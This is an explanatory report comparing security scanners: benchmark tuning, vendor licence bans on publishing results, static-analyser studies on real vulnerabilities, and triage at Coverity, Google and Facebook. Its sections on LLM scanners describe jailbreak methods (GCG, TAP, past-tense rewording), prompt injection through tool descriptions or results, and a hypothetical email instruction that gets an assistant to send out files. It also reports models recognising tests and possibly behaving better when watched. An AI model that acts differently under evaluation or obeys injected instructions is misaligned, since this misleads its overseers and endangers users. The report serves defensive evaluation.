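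Miller and Heymann trace terms like these, known as DeWitt clauses, to 1983 in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, a statement responding to a US executive order of May 2021. Oracle changed its licence in 1983 after a conference paper compared the speed of seven database systems, including its own.

In 2009 Miller and a colleague compared the results of two leading static analysers, Fortify and Coverity, with those of a skilled analyst who had examined the same program by hand. The tools found only a small part of the serious flaws the analyst had found, and reported thousands of weaknesses with no bearing on security. The tools' licences allowed them to publish these results at the time, but both licences later forbade it. Years afterwards, one company's lawyers demanded that the university rescind the paper, but the university refused and won.

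Toyota researchers published a comparison of static analysers in 2014 and later withdrew it "for IP reasons", according to GrammaTech's *Using Benchmarks to Assess Static Analysis Tools*. GrammaTech doesn't say whether a vendor had complained.

These clauses affect which scores reach the public. Vendors publish only their good results, and customers who have seen worse ones can't disclose them. The published scores will therefore be flattering even on a benchmark that no vendor has tuned for.

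The licences of open-source LLM scanners contain no such ban. Erez and colleagues did not need NVIDIA's permission to report how badly some of garak's detectors performed, and anyone can repeat their test.

### Proven tuning and the incentive to tune

Only one of these vendors has described developing a product against the Benchmark. SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (2019) explains how its developers used the test pages to build a new analyser. At first, the analyser caught 27% of the injection flaws and flagged 21% of the harmless pages. After the developers studied its mistakes and changed it to follow data through lists and objects, it caught 74% of the flaws and flagged 30% of the harmless pages.

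SonarSource then dropped 372 of the 1,572 injection pages because it considered them unreasonable. Some contain a flaw in code that can never run, which SonarSource thinks a tool should report anyway. On the remaining 1,200 pages the tool scored 84, with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1%. The objections are reasonable and SonarSource published its edited version of the test, but a vendor that chooses which pages count will usually score higher. In 2023 a customer posted a score of about 46 for a newer version on the whole Benchmark. He first had to repair OWASP's script for importing SonarQube's results, and some categories still looked wrong, so we can't tell from either score how good the tool is.

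This kind of tuning may well have improved the product. Real programs are full of lists and objects, and a tool that can follow data through them should find more real flaws.

ShiftLeft's white paper describes the other kind. All 290 of its tool's false alarms on the Benchmark came from three short pieces of code, repeated in many pages. In one, the program chooses what to do next based on the second letter of "ABC", which is always B, so the dangerous choice never runs. ShiftLeft writes that it could have handled all three pieces, which would have eliminated the false alarms and raised its score to 100. It decided not to because it would never run such heavy calculations in the real product and thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to run them for the test. Another vendor could have added them without disclosing it.

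GrammaTech faced a similar choice after its tool, CodeSonar, scored zero in one category of the Toyota tests, partly because a check is off by default. Its developers could have changed the tool to report the other examples it missed, but it would then have raised too many false alarms on customers' code.

The only evidence against FindSecBugs is its scores, which rose from under 12 to 39 within six minor releases. The consultancy Secodis considers it "pretty clear" that the tool's developers tuned it to the Benchmark. They probably did use the test, but the scores don't show whether they worked like SonarSource or memorised the answers. Suto's claim that some vendors had programmed their scanners to recognise teaching sites has even less support, because he named no vendor and gave no example. The evidence against Contrast consists of a motive and an old friendship.

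The motive to tune a tool to the test can be strong. The customer who posted the score of 46 wrote that auditors for the App Defense Alliance, an industry certification scheme, now want to see a static analyser's Benchmark result alongside its findings.

A tester could detect tuning by changing details of the test cases. If a tool handles "ABC" correctly but fails when the program uses a different string, someone has tuned it to that page rather than to the general flaw. None of these vendors reports such a test. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark* (Konstantinov and Iarlykanova, 2025) reports detection rates of 80–100% on the Benchmark and 0% on its own realistic examples, but those examples involve different kinds of flaw, so the drop isn't evidence of tuning.

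### Models trained on public attacks

Web scanner vendors were suspected of tuning their scanners to the test. With LLM scanners, the developer of the target model has the motive to tune the model to the test, because a low attack success rate makes it look safe. The closest web equivalent would be a site owner who blocks the exact strings a scanner sends but leaves the flaw in place.

Developers train models on public attacks, and some say so. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations and turned them into about 262,000 training examples, released with *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024). The institute then trained its Tülu 3 models on part of this data and used other prompts from the same collection in their safety tests. Developers ought to train against attacks they know of, but it is a mistake to read the resulting score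 as an estimate of how the model will handle attacks it hasn't seen.

An experiment in *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) shows how narrow the benefit can be. The researchers trained a model specifically against GCG, an attack that adds a string of odd characters to a request. The model became very resistant to GCG but held up much less well against attacks such as TAP, in which another language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language. This case is as well documented as SonarSource's because the researchers did the training themselves.

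The evidence for commercial models is less direct. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reworded harmful requests from a public benchmark to ask how people *used to* do these things. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% with the original requests to 88% with up to 20 rewordings of each. Part of that increase comes from the extra attempts, which would raise any success rate. Still, the change of tense is trivial, and a model that had learned to refuse the substance of the requests should have refused more of the reworded versions. When the researchers added past-tense examples to a model's training, the attack stopped working, so the gap was in what the training had covered.

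This doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on that benchmark. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, and a model could learn from many sources to refuse harmful requests in their usual phrasing.

Defences added around a model have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Because these attacks were stronger as well as new, the result doesn't show which defences fitted the old prompts too closely and which were weak all along.

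Sakib and colleagues' experiment avoids that difficulty because it changed only the position of the hostile instruction. Gemini-3-Flash rarely obeyed the instruction in a tool's result, where most tests put it, but usually obeyed it in the tool's description. Training against the usual test would produce this pattern. But GPT-4.1 did far worse when the instruction was in the tool's result, so the pattern alone doesn't show that Gemini was trained this way.

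A researcher could test for familiarity with a scanner's prompts by rewriting each of garak's fixed prompts and running both sets on two models. The first model would be older than the prompts, to check that the rewritten ones are equally strong, and the second would be current. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each set succeeds 40% of the time on the old model, but on the current model the originals succeed 5% of the time and the rewritten prompts 25%. The current model would be safer, since even the rewritten prompts succeed less often on it than on the old model. But 20 of the 35 points by which garak's score improved would come from familiarity with the original prompts.

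Scanners that generate new prompts for every test, as Giskard and promptfoo do, make it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers. A developer can still tune a model to a particular scanner by running the scanner thousands of times and training the model on the kinds of prompts it tends to generate.

### Who owns the LLM scanners

NVIDIA owns garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT and Meta owns CyberSecEval. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying promptfoo. All four companies also develop language models, so a buyer who compares models with one of these tools may be using a test owned by the developer of one of those models. Of the five main tools, only Giskard comes from a company whose business is testing, and that company also has a commercial interest because it sells a product.

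The vendors in Suto's study were in the same position with their demonstration sites, and so, to a lesser extent, was Contrast. As with Contrast, the four companies have a motive to tilt their scanners in favour of their own models, but no published evidence shows that any of them has done so.

Open source code limits an owner's ability to bias a tool unnoticed. Anyone can read garak's prompts and detectors, run an old version, or rescore the saved replies with a different judge. A rule that favored NVIDIA's models would be visible in the code. Omissions are harder to notice. The owner decides which attacks to add, which detectors to repair first and what runs by default, and most users never change the defaults. An unintended example is CodeSonar's zero, which came partly from a check that the Toyota researchers hadn't switched on.

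The evaluator could also favor the scanner owner's models. Someone who tests an OpenAI model with promptfoo and chooses an OpenAI model to grade the replies will soon get the scanner, the judge and the target from one company. Even without deliberate bias, evaluators make different numbers of mistakes on different models' replies, and a judge may be more likely to accept replies in the style of closely related models. To check for this, people would have to label a sample of replies from the owner's model and from a competitor's, and compare the judge's TPR and FPR on each. This would detect accidental bias as well as deliberate bias, and the accidental kind is probably more common.

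### Targets that recognise a test

A language model can also detect that it is being tested. In alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it acts on its own, some models' reasoning has included statements that the situation may be a test.

These observations come from alignment tests and not from scanners. A model that voices the suspicion also doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it.

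Many of a scanner's probes would still give useful results if the model recognized them. A model that identifies a DAN prompt as a well-known jailbreak and refuses it will refuse it from a real attacker too. Recognition is more likely to distort tests of agents, which often involve an invented company, a few unconvincing emails and a hostile instruction in one of them. If a model ignores the instruction because the scene looks staged, the measured attack success rate will be lower than it would be in an office with real emails. A tester can check for this by running the same attack in a plain setting and a carefully realistic one, and comparing the success rates.

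Web applications can also recognise scanners, to a limited extent. The log on Acunetix's test site recorded which product had visited and which folder it had run from. But a site treats a scanner differently only if somebody has programmed it to, and an investigator can find that code. A model may behave better under test without its developers having intended it, and an investigator has no equivalent code to find.

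## Tests on real vulnerabilities

A vendor can tune a scanner to a test site, but it is harder to tune one to programmers' mistakes that nobody noticed for years. Many such mistakes now have a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of security flaws. If the program is open source, anyone can also look up the change that fixed the flaw.

*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) describes running the tools on Python programs as they stood immediately before a vulnerability was fixed, and counting only the findings that match the type of flaw. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) instead use 815 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects, to see whether a tool could have warned code reviewers.

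Tests on real vulnerabilities measure misses better than false alarms, because a warning about another part of the code may point to a real flaw that nobody has documented. Testers can get some idea of false alarms by running the tool again on the fixed version, where a warning about the old flaw should disappear.

### C programs

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran six static analysers on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Five analysers were free, and the sixth was a commercial product, which they left unnamed to protect its maker. The programs, which include OpenSSL and PHP, have 1.15 million lines of code in total. For 81 of the vulnerabilities, the team used old versions of the software. The other 111 came from a collection whose makers had put old vulnerabilities back into newer versions.

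Lipp and colleagues had to decide what counted as finding a flaw. A fix usually changes the line where the mistake is, but analysers tend to mark the place where the damage would occur. In one function of the library Libxml2, for example, the mistake is a size calculation on the third line that can overflow. None of the six tools flagged that line, but three flagged later lines that use the wrong size. The team therefore judged detection by function rather than by line. They found the mistake and its effect in the same function for 92% of the 111 reinserted flaws.

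They then applied four definitions of a hit:

| What counts as a hit | Missed by the best analyser | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| The same, with the right class of flaw | 70% | 57% |
| A warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| The same, with the right class of flaw | 80% | 69% |

The commercial product was the best single analyser under all four definitions. CodeQL, a free analyser that turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, did worse partly because it never finished analysing one set of programs. After two weeks and several retries, the team scored it zero on the 59 flaws in that set.

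Under the loosest definition, the best combination of tools found 34 more flaws than the commercial product alone, but it also marked another 15% of all functions. That is about 8,300 functions, or over 240 for each additional flaw. Marking that many extra functions at random would have found at least 13 of the flaws the commercial product missed.

### Java programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven free tools on the artificial flaws in the OWASP Benchmark and on 165 real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Building the real set took 13.5 person-months. They kept a vulnerable and a fixed version for each real flaw, and three security experts checked where in the code it was.

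| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Real flaws: right file, any class | Real flaws: right method and type | Of those, still flagged after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast Scan | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecBugs | 83% | 34 | 17 | 16 |
| Semgrep | 80% | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49% | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 30% | 57 | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube | 27% | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 14% | 29 | 4 | 4 |

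The F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the counts of real flaws, but a tool must find at least 73% of the flaws to reach an F1 of 84%. Contrast's scanner therefore found at least 73% of the artificial flaws, but only one of the 165 real ones, or 0.6%. This scanner is a static analyser, not the interactive tool for which Contrast advertised 92%. Horusec, which mostly searches the code for text patterns, did poorly on the Benchmark but found the most real flaws, 12.7%. Together, the seven tools found 48 of the real flaws, or 29%.

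One library lowers these figures. Of the 165 flaws, 38 are from jackson-databind, which converts data into Java objects, and the tools found none of those 38. Without that library, Horusec's rate would be 16.5% and the combined rate 38%, so the tools would still have missed most of the remaining flaws.

Results are no better in newer studies of other languages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, tested six analysers on 320 real vulnerabilities, and each one missed over 90% of them.

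### Why artificial flaws are easier to find

The C analyser Infer shows a similar gap. In an earlier study that Lipp and colleagues cite, it found 79% of the flaws it was tested on in Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. In their own tests on real programs, it was one of the three weakest tools, although they had to use a 2018 version.

Path traversal uses "../../" to reach files elsewhere on the server, as in WackoPicko's photo uploads. Li and colleagues compare an artificial example with a real one. In the artificial example, the program reads a value from a cookie and uses it in a file name a few lines later, in the same method. In the real one, CVE-2018-9159, one method receives the path, cleans it inadequately and stores it in the object. Another method later reads the stored path and opens the file. To find this flaw, a tool has to connect the two methods and recognise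 that the cleaning doesn't work. SpotBugs and CodeQL found every artificial path traversal flaw but only about a sixth of the real ones.

Few of the misses in the Java study were due to a lack of rules. Of the 117 flaws that every tool missed, only three had no rule in any tool. Li and colleagues attribute roughly four-fifths of the misses to inadequate rules. They consider about one in seven hard for any static analyser to find, such as flaws that let an attacker use up a server's memory. CodeQL had rules for the types of 140 of the 165 flaws but found 11, so a product's list of supported flaw types is a poor guide to what it finds.

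Gaps in the rules matter more in Rust. The six analysers each supported between 7 and 18 types of flaw, while the 320 vulnerabilities belonged to 84 types. The tools were not designed to find many of the flaws they missed.

Finding some flaws also requires knowing what the program is for. One vulnerability in HAProxy, which distributes web traffic between servers, involved a message with an empty value in the header that gives its length. The fix was to reject such messages. A tool without a rule about that header has no basis for flagging code that accepts them.

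These studies also make the tools look worse than they are, because a flaw that a developer's own analyser catches before release never gets a CVE number. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser, so the flaws in their test are partly those left after developers had used such tools to remove the easy ones. The results show how many of the remaining flaws a buyer can expect another tool to find, but underestimate how many mistakes the tools catch in everyday work.

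### A warning in the right file

The definition of a hit can change the result more than the choice of tool. In the Java study, Semgrep, which matches code against written patterns, found 60 flaws and ranked first when any warning in the right file counted. When the warning had to name the right method and type of flaw, Semgrep found nine and tied for fourth.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, November 2026) shows why the loose definition is risky. It is by far the largest study of this kind, covering 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. A tool flags a snapshot if it reports at least one qualifying problem in the files that the fix changed. The 2026 release of CodeQL flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable snapshots and 21.3% of the fixed ones, and Semgrep flagged 46.5% and 47.9%. By the OWASP Benchmark's formula, TPR minus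 FPR, both tools would score about −1 percentage point, no better than flagging at random.

If CodeQL had often detected the flaw and stopped warning after the fix, it would have flagged clearly more vulnerable snapshots than fixed ones. Some warnings may have been correct and stayed because the tool couldn't detect that the fix worked. Many others were unrelated to the flaw. In HAProxy, the 2024 release of CodeQL warned about an overflow check in the right file, and gave the same warning after the fix because the fix hadn't changed that check. In the projects where scores had dropped most sharply between years, Tang and colleagues found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings were on a line that the fix changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions don't apply to the whole set.

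CodeQL's F1 rose from 0.12 in its 2021 release to 0.29 in its 2026 release, but only because the newer release flagged about three times as many snapshots, both vulnerable and fixed. Of the seven tool versions, only Infer's 2024 release did noticeably better than chance, flagging 10.2% of the vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of the fixed ones. Infer's 2026 release no longer did noticeably better than chance.

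Testers who look only at a scanner's findings can also mistake code it failed to read for safe code. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the tool logged an error reading the code or ran out of time on part of it, yet every run reported success.

### New web applications

For dynamic scanners, the closest study is a Stanford University audit, *Vulnerability Factors in New Web Applications*. Bau, Wang and colleagues ran versions of Acunetix, WebInspect, AppScan and Qualys from about 2011 on 27 new applications. Startups had written 19 of them. For the other eight, the researchers hired freelancers to build a photo-sharing site for youth sports teams and told them it had to be secure. No vendor could have tuned its scanner to these sites.

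The researchers checked the reported cross-site scripting and injection flaws by hand or with the developers. AppScan found 254 in total, Qualys 248, Acunetix 177 and WebInspect 102. But WebInspect found the most flaws on six of the applications, and Qualys on only four. On 11 applications at least one scanner found more than ten serious flaws, and on each of those another scanner found two or fewer.

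Because of this variation, the differences between the scanners' average results were not statistically significant. The scanners may still differ in quality, but 27 applications were too few to show it. A ranking from a single test site, such as WackoPicko, is therefore weak evidence of which scanner will do best on another site. Bau and colleagues advise buyers to test scanners in their own environment and to consider using more than one.

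The audit has no list of the flaws that all four scanners missed, so it can't give a detection rate. It does show gaps in coverage. No scanner got past the first page of one startup's application, which built nearly all its pages with JavaScript in the browser.

### Static analysis of code that LLMs write

Static analysers have also become part of LLM testing. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the one CyberSecEval uses, the Insecure Code Detector. It has 189 rules for 50 types of insecure practice in eight programming languages. Some rules are written for Semgrep, some for Weggli (a similar tool for C and C++), and the rest are plain text patterns.

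CyberSecEval uses a detector to search open-source code for insecure lines, such as a call to strcpy. For each one, it either gives the model the ten preceding lines and asks what comes next, or describes similar code in words and asks the model to write it. The same detector then checks the model's answer. On average, the models that Bhatt and colleagues tested wrote insecure code 30% of the time.

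They labelled 50 answers in each language by hand to measure the detector's accuracy. Its precision was 96%, and it caught 79% of the insecure answers. The detector flagged 30% of answers in the whole test, so if those figures hold there, about 36% were actually insecure (30% × 0.96 / 0.79). Brokman and colleagues later found more errors than this.

The 79% figure may not hold for the insecure code a model writes in ordinary use. The test uses the same rules to choose its cases and mark the answers, so a type of flaw without a rule never gets its own test case, and the detector misses it if it turns up in an answer. The rules also look for risky habits in short pieces of code, which is much easier than finding the flaws in Lipp's or Li's studies. Bhatt and colleagues say that the detector looks for insecure practices, not specific vulnerabilities. They also warn that it produces false positives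 and false negatives, that models may have seen the open-source code in training, and that the test covers only English prompts and single replies.

They report that models that write better code also write less secure code, but part of this pattern comes from how they measure quality. They score quality by how closely an answer resembles the original code, which is insecure. A model that copied the original exactly would get the highest quality score and fail the security test.

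*LLMSecCode* (Rydén, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) includes CyberSecEval in a larger set of tests that also uses CodeQL and Bandit, a Python analyser. Llama 2 7B Chat had the best security result, with no vulnerability found in 76.5% of its answers. Because static analysers miss so many real flaws, this is weak evidence that those answers were secure.

### Would an LLM scanner have found it?

The same design would suit LLM scanners. A tester would take weaknesses found in deployed chatbots and agents, recreate each product as it was before the fix, and check whether garak or promptfoo reports the problem. A limited search found no such study. The studies of LLM scanners described above also don't compare scan scores with later incidents, so they can't show whether a product with a low attack success rate is less likely to be attacked successfully.

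Developers already rely on scans. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), NVIDIA describes garak as a "highest-priority assessment" of its models before release. The paper does not credit this as open-ended red teaming, because garak covers known types of weakness and the criterion requires experts who look for new ones.

Recreating the old product would be the hardest part. Lipp and colleagues could download an old version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, but a company that runs a chatbot can change the model, its instructions and its filters without keeping a public copy. Outsiders could start with open-source applications that have flaws with CVE numbers and run on models anyone can download. For other products, the companies would have to run the test themselves or give researchers access to old versions.

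The scanner version would also have to predate the flaw's disclosure. Developers add published attacks to scanners, so a current version might contain the one that exposed the flaw. If a scanner uses an LLM to write its attacks, the LLM's training data should also end before the flaw became public.

A hit would need to be defined as carefully as it is for static analysers. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send a user's files to a stranger. A scanner that gets the same assistant to swear has found a different weakness, and counting it as a hit would be like crediting a static analyser for any warning in the right file. A strict tester would require the scanner to deliver the instruction through a document or message and get files sent out of the system. The tester should then repeat the scan on the fixed version, where the attack should work much less often.

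A model's replies vary, so each scan would need many tries. If an attack works 2% of the time, garak's default of five replies has about a 10% chance of including at least one success. About 150 replies would raise that chance to 95%.

Testing whether scores predict incidents would take a different study, in which researchers scan many applications with the same settings and record which ones have a security incident over the next year. They would have to adjust for how many people use each application and what it can do, since a popular agent with access to payments attracts more attacks than a small company's help page. They would also have to know which teams acted on the results. If the teams with the worst scores fixed their applications, the scores might not predict incidents, even though the scans had been useful.

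Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 8% of the applications with bad scores have an incident within a year, compared with 4% of those with good scores. Researchers would need about 550 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Companies would also have to report incidents they might prefer to keep quiet.

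## Field studies of triage

A scanner's report of a real flaw achieves nothing unless somebody reads it, believes it and fixes the problem. Among security teams, triage means deciding which findings are real, which matter and who should fix them. Most published accounts of triage concern static analysers, whose makers have had to persuade thousands of programmers to act on warnings.

### Why developers gave up on static analysers

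Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. Those who couldn't show the interviewers their own code ran FindBugs, a free analyser for Java, on an open-source project and explained aloud what they were doing.

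All 20 developers thought such tools were worth having. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adapt to their needs, and 15 that they fitted badly into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, including false positives and the number of warnings. One developer got a warning about a line and couldn't find out what was wrong with it or what to write instead. Some said that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tool presented its results better, so greater accuracy alone would not have satisfied these developers.

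The sample is small, and everyone in it had already used a static analyser. People who never tried one may have other reasons.

### What Coverity, Google and Facebook learned

Three larger accounts come from people who built the tools. The builders had data that outsiders lack, but also an interest in showing that their work succeeded, so their accounts are most convincing where they describe their own failures.

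Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe selling Coverity's static analyser to about 700 customers. In their experience, having more than 30% false reports easily caused problems, because people ignored the tool and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Users who had lost trust then labelled complicated real bugs as false too. People also tended to dismiss the whole product if the first three or so reports were wrong. For their established checks, Bessey and colleagues aimed for less than 20% false reports.

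Users also labelled reports false when they didn't understand them. Coverity therefore dropped some checks that worked. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because such errors were easier to find than to explain. The 20% and 30% figures are the company's own, and a Coverity licence from 2009 forbade customers to publish comparisons that might have tested them.

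*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs. In 2006 the company began scanning all its Java code every night and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers opened. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the others were real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix.

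The third attempt showed the warnings during code review, when a colleague reads each change before it joins the main code. Google dropped this system in 2011, partly because false positives had made engineers lose confidence in it. Its successor, Tricorder, also posts warnings at code review but is stricter about which checks it accepts: fewer than 10% of a check's warnings may be "effective false positives", warnings that developers see and do nothing useful about. Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily.

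By this definition, a correct warning is a false positive if the developer misunderstands it. About once a week, a programmer complained that one Tricorder check had miscounted. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped after the team reworded the message. Each warning has a "Please fix" and a "Not useful" button, and the team switches off an analyser when complaints pass the 10% limit. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day. Fewer than 5% of clicks were therefore complaints, but this excludes warnings that nobody clicked on.

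Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, first ran Facebook's analyser Infer every night on the company's Android code and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer instead posted comments on new changes during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. The developers said that a nightly report made them drop one problem and recall another, and that it often concerned code they had never worked on.

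This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. The nightly scan reported old bugs in code already in use, while the code review comments were about new mistakes. Google's surveys suggest that this difference matters a lot. Developers considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building their code to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code they had already submitted. Testing and review had probably removed the worst mistakes from the submitted code. Some of the rise at Facebook therefore probably came from showing developers more important bugs, not only from better timing.

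Facebook accepts more false positives from security checks than from other checks, because a missed security flaw can do more damage. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a programmer's change only when the type of finding is very reliable. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go on a list that specialists search when they review a project. In six months, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe flaws at code review and found 122 in existing code. Employees acted on about 80% of its reports.

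Distefano and colleagues don't publish a false positive rate, because judging every report in code that changes daily would take too long. They report about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. That number includes only flaws that people found in other ways, so the real number may be higher.

### How rare flaws ruin precision

An evaluator's precision depends on its own error rates and on how often attacks really succeed. If p is the share of replies in which the attack succeeded, the ratio of real to false findings is

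real / false = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

A better evaluator raises the ratio of the true positive rate (TPR) to the false positive rate (FPR), but it can't change p, the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on the target. When p is 5%, there are 19 harmless replies for each harmful one, so TPR must be 19 times FPR for half of the findings to be real.

In a hypothetical scan of 4,000 replies, 5% of attacks succeed and the evaluator has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 15%. It flags 160 of the 200 successful attacks and 570 of the 3,800 harmless replies. Of these 730 findings, 22% are real. At Suto's 15 minutes each, checking them all takes about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

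Fifteen minutes per alarm is realistic for static analysis. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, and that about three-quarters of the alarms are false. Nobody appears to have timed the same work for LLM scanners. A reviewer who only had to read a short reply might need two minutes, which would reduce the total to 24 hours. But checking whether the attack works again and whether the result matters takes longer.

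The invented evaluator would need an FPR under 1.8% to keep false findings below Coverity's 30%, and under 0.5% to keep them below Google's 10%. Some real evaluators come fairly close to these rates. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the GPT-4o judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts with written criteria had a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 0.8%, which would give a precision of 84% in the invented example.

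A safer target reduces the work of checking findings only slightly. If 1% of attacks succeed, the team does 86% as much checking as it would for the less safe target and gets a fifth as many real findings.

Grouping similar findings helps more. Suppose the 730 findings fall into 120 groups, and the findings in each group share an attack technique and a harmful goal. Checking one finding per group would take 30 hours, but it could miss real findings because a group can contain both real and false ones. If one finding in a group of six is real, a single random check misses it five times out of six. Checking three findings per group would miss it half the time and take up to 90 hours.

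A second evaluator can also review the flagged replies before people see them. If it confirms 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, 144 real and 114 false findings remain.

| Method | Findings left | Real | Precision | Checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 730 | 160 | 22% | 730 | 182.5 |
| 120 groups, three checks each | 730 | 160 | 22% | up to 360 | up to 90 |
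| Second evaluator | 258 | 144 | 56% | 258 | 64.5 |
| Second evaluator, then 60 groups, three checks each | 258 | 144 | 56% | up to 180 | up to 45 |

The second evaluator saves almost 120 hours but discards 16 real findings, so the scan now misses 56 of the 200 successful attacks. The saving depends on the two evaluators making different mistakes. If the second one repeated 60% of the first one's false alarms, 486 findings would remain and only 30% would be real. A team can estimate how many real findings it is losing by reading a sample of the 472 discarded replies, though a sample of 100 would contain only about three.

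### Findings without a line of code to fix

Little published evidence shows how teams triage findings from LLM scanners. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations that develop generative AI, starts from problems that earlier research left open, namely that procedures are often ambiguous and that domain experts, red teamers and users collaborate little with each other or with the automated tools. The study also cites a recommendation that organisations decide in advance how they will report, disclose and mitigate what they find. The makers of garak and promptfoo have publicly discussed the causes of false alarms, but these discussions can't show how many findings users check or fix. Nobody appears to have published a fix rate for an LLM scanner, as has been done for Infer.

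*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account from practice. It draws on more than 80 operations by the Microsoft team that built PyRIT. It presents case studies but gives no totals for false alarms or hours spent. The paper describes ordinary security flaws as usually "reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity". Harmful replies from a language model often have none of these qualities.

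A prompt that worked once may fail the next time, so a developer who retries it only a few times may close a real report as a false alarm or think a useless fix has worked. If an attack succeeds on one try in five, a developer needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Coverity's customers wanted the same results from every scan, even after they had changed their code, so the company banned randomness from its analyser and tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release. Developers of an LLM scanner can't guarantee such stable results, because the randomness is in the target.

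It's also harder to say what to fix after a jailbreak. One of Microsoft's operations found a video-processing service using an outdated version of FFmpeg that could let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. A jailbreak has no single faulty component to replace. Developers can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, filter its replies or remove one of its tools, but any of these may leave variants of the attack working or cause a new problem. A company that rents its model from another developer may not be able to retrain it.

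Severity depends on where the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that could help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and a failure would be far more dangerous with the records. They also think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it with a jailbreak. A scanner that sends jailbreaks to a model outside any application can't measure either difference.

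The right reviewer may also be hard to find. PyRIT's LLM judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity. Microsoft's team had to ask specialists to assess some replies that neither it nor a language model could judge. Web scanner reports are rarely distressing to read, but LLM replies can be, so the team recommends giving reviewers mental health support and a way to step back from the work.

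Finally, one weakness can produce hundreds of findings. If a model drops its safeguards whenever it plays a certain character, a scanner that combines this character with 200 harmful requests can report 200 successes. Static analysers also report the same mistake repeatedly, but those reports are easier to group because they often share a function or a line of code. Coverity could carry a user's verdict over to the next scan if the same error appeared. When a scanner writes new prompts for every test, its findings don't exactly match earlier ones, so a team has to group them by technique and goal, and will sometimes group them wrongly.

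### 573 findings in three hours

AI agents can now run the scan, which increases the number of findings without adding anyone to check them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* presents an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attacks, writes the code and produces a report. In a test on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the agent launched 674 attacks toward 68 harmful goals and reported 573 findings after about three hours, for work that Dreadnode says used to take weeks.

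This claim comes from the company that built the agent, and the company didn't time a human team on the same task. It acknowledges that it hasn't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that a full assessment would take days. The agent plausibly still saved setup time, since nobody had to write any code. But reviewing the 573 findings at 15 minutes each would take 143 hours, almost 50 times as long as the scan. The paper describes a screen where people can correct the automatic verdicts, but doesn't report how many verdicts they checked or changed.

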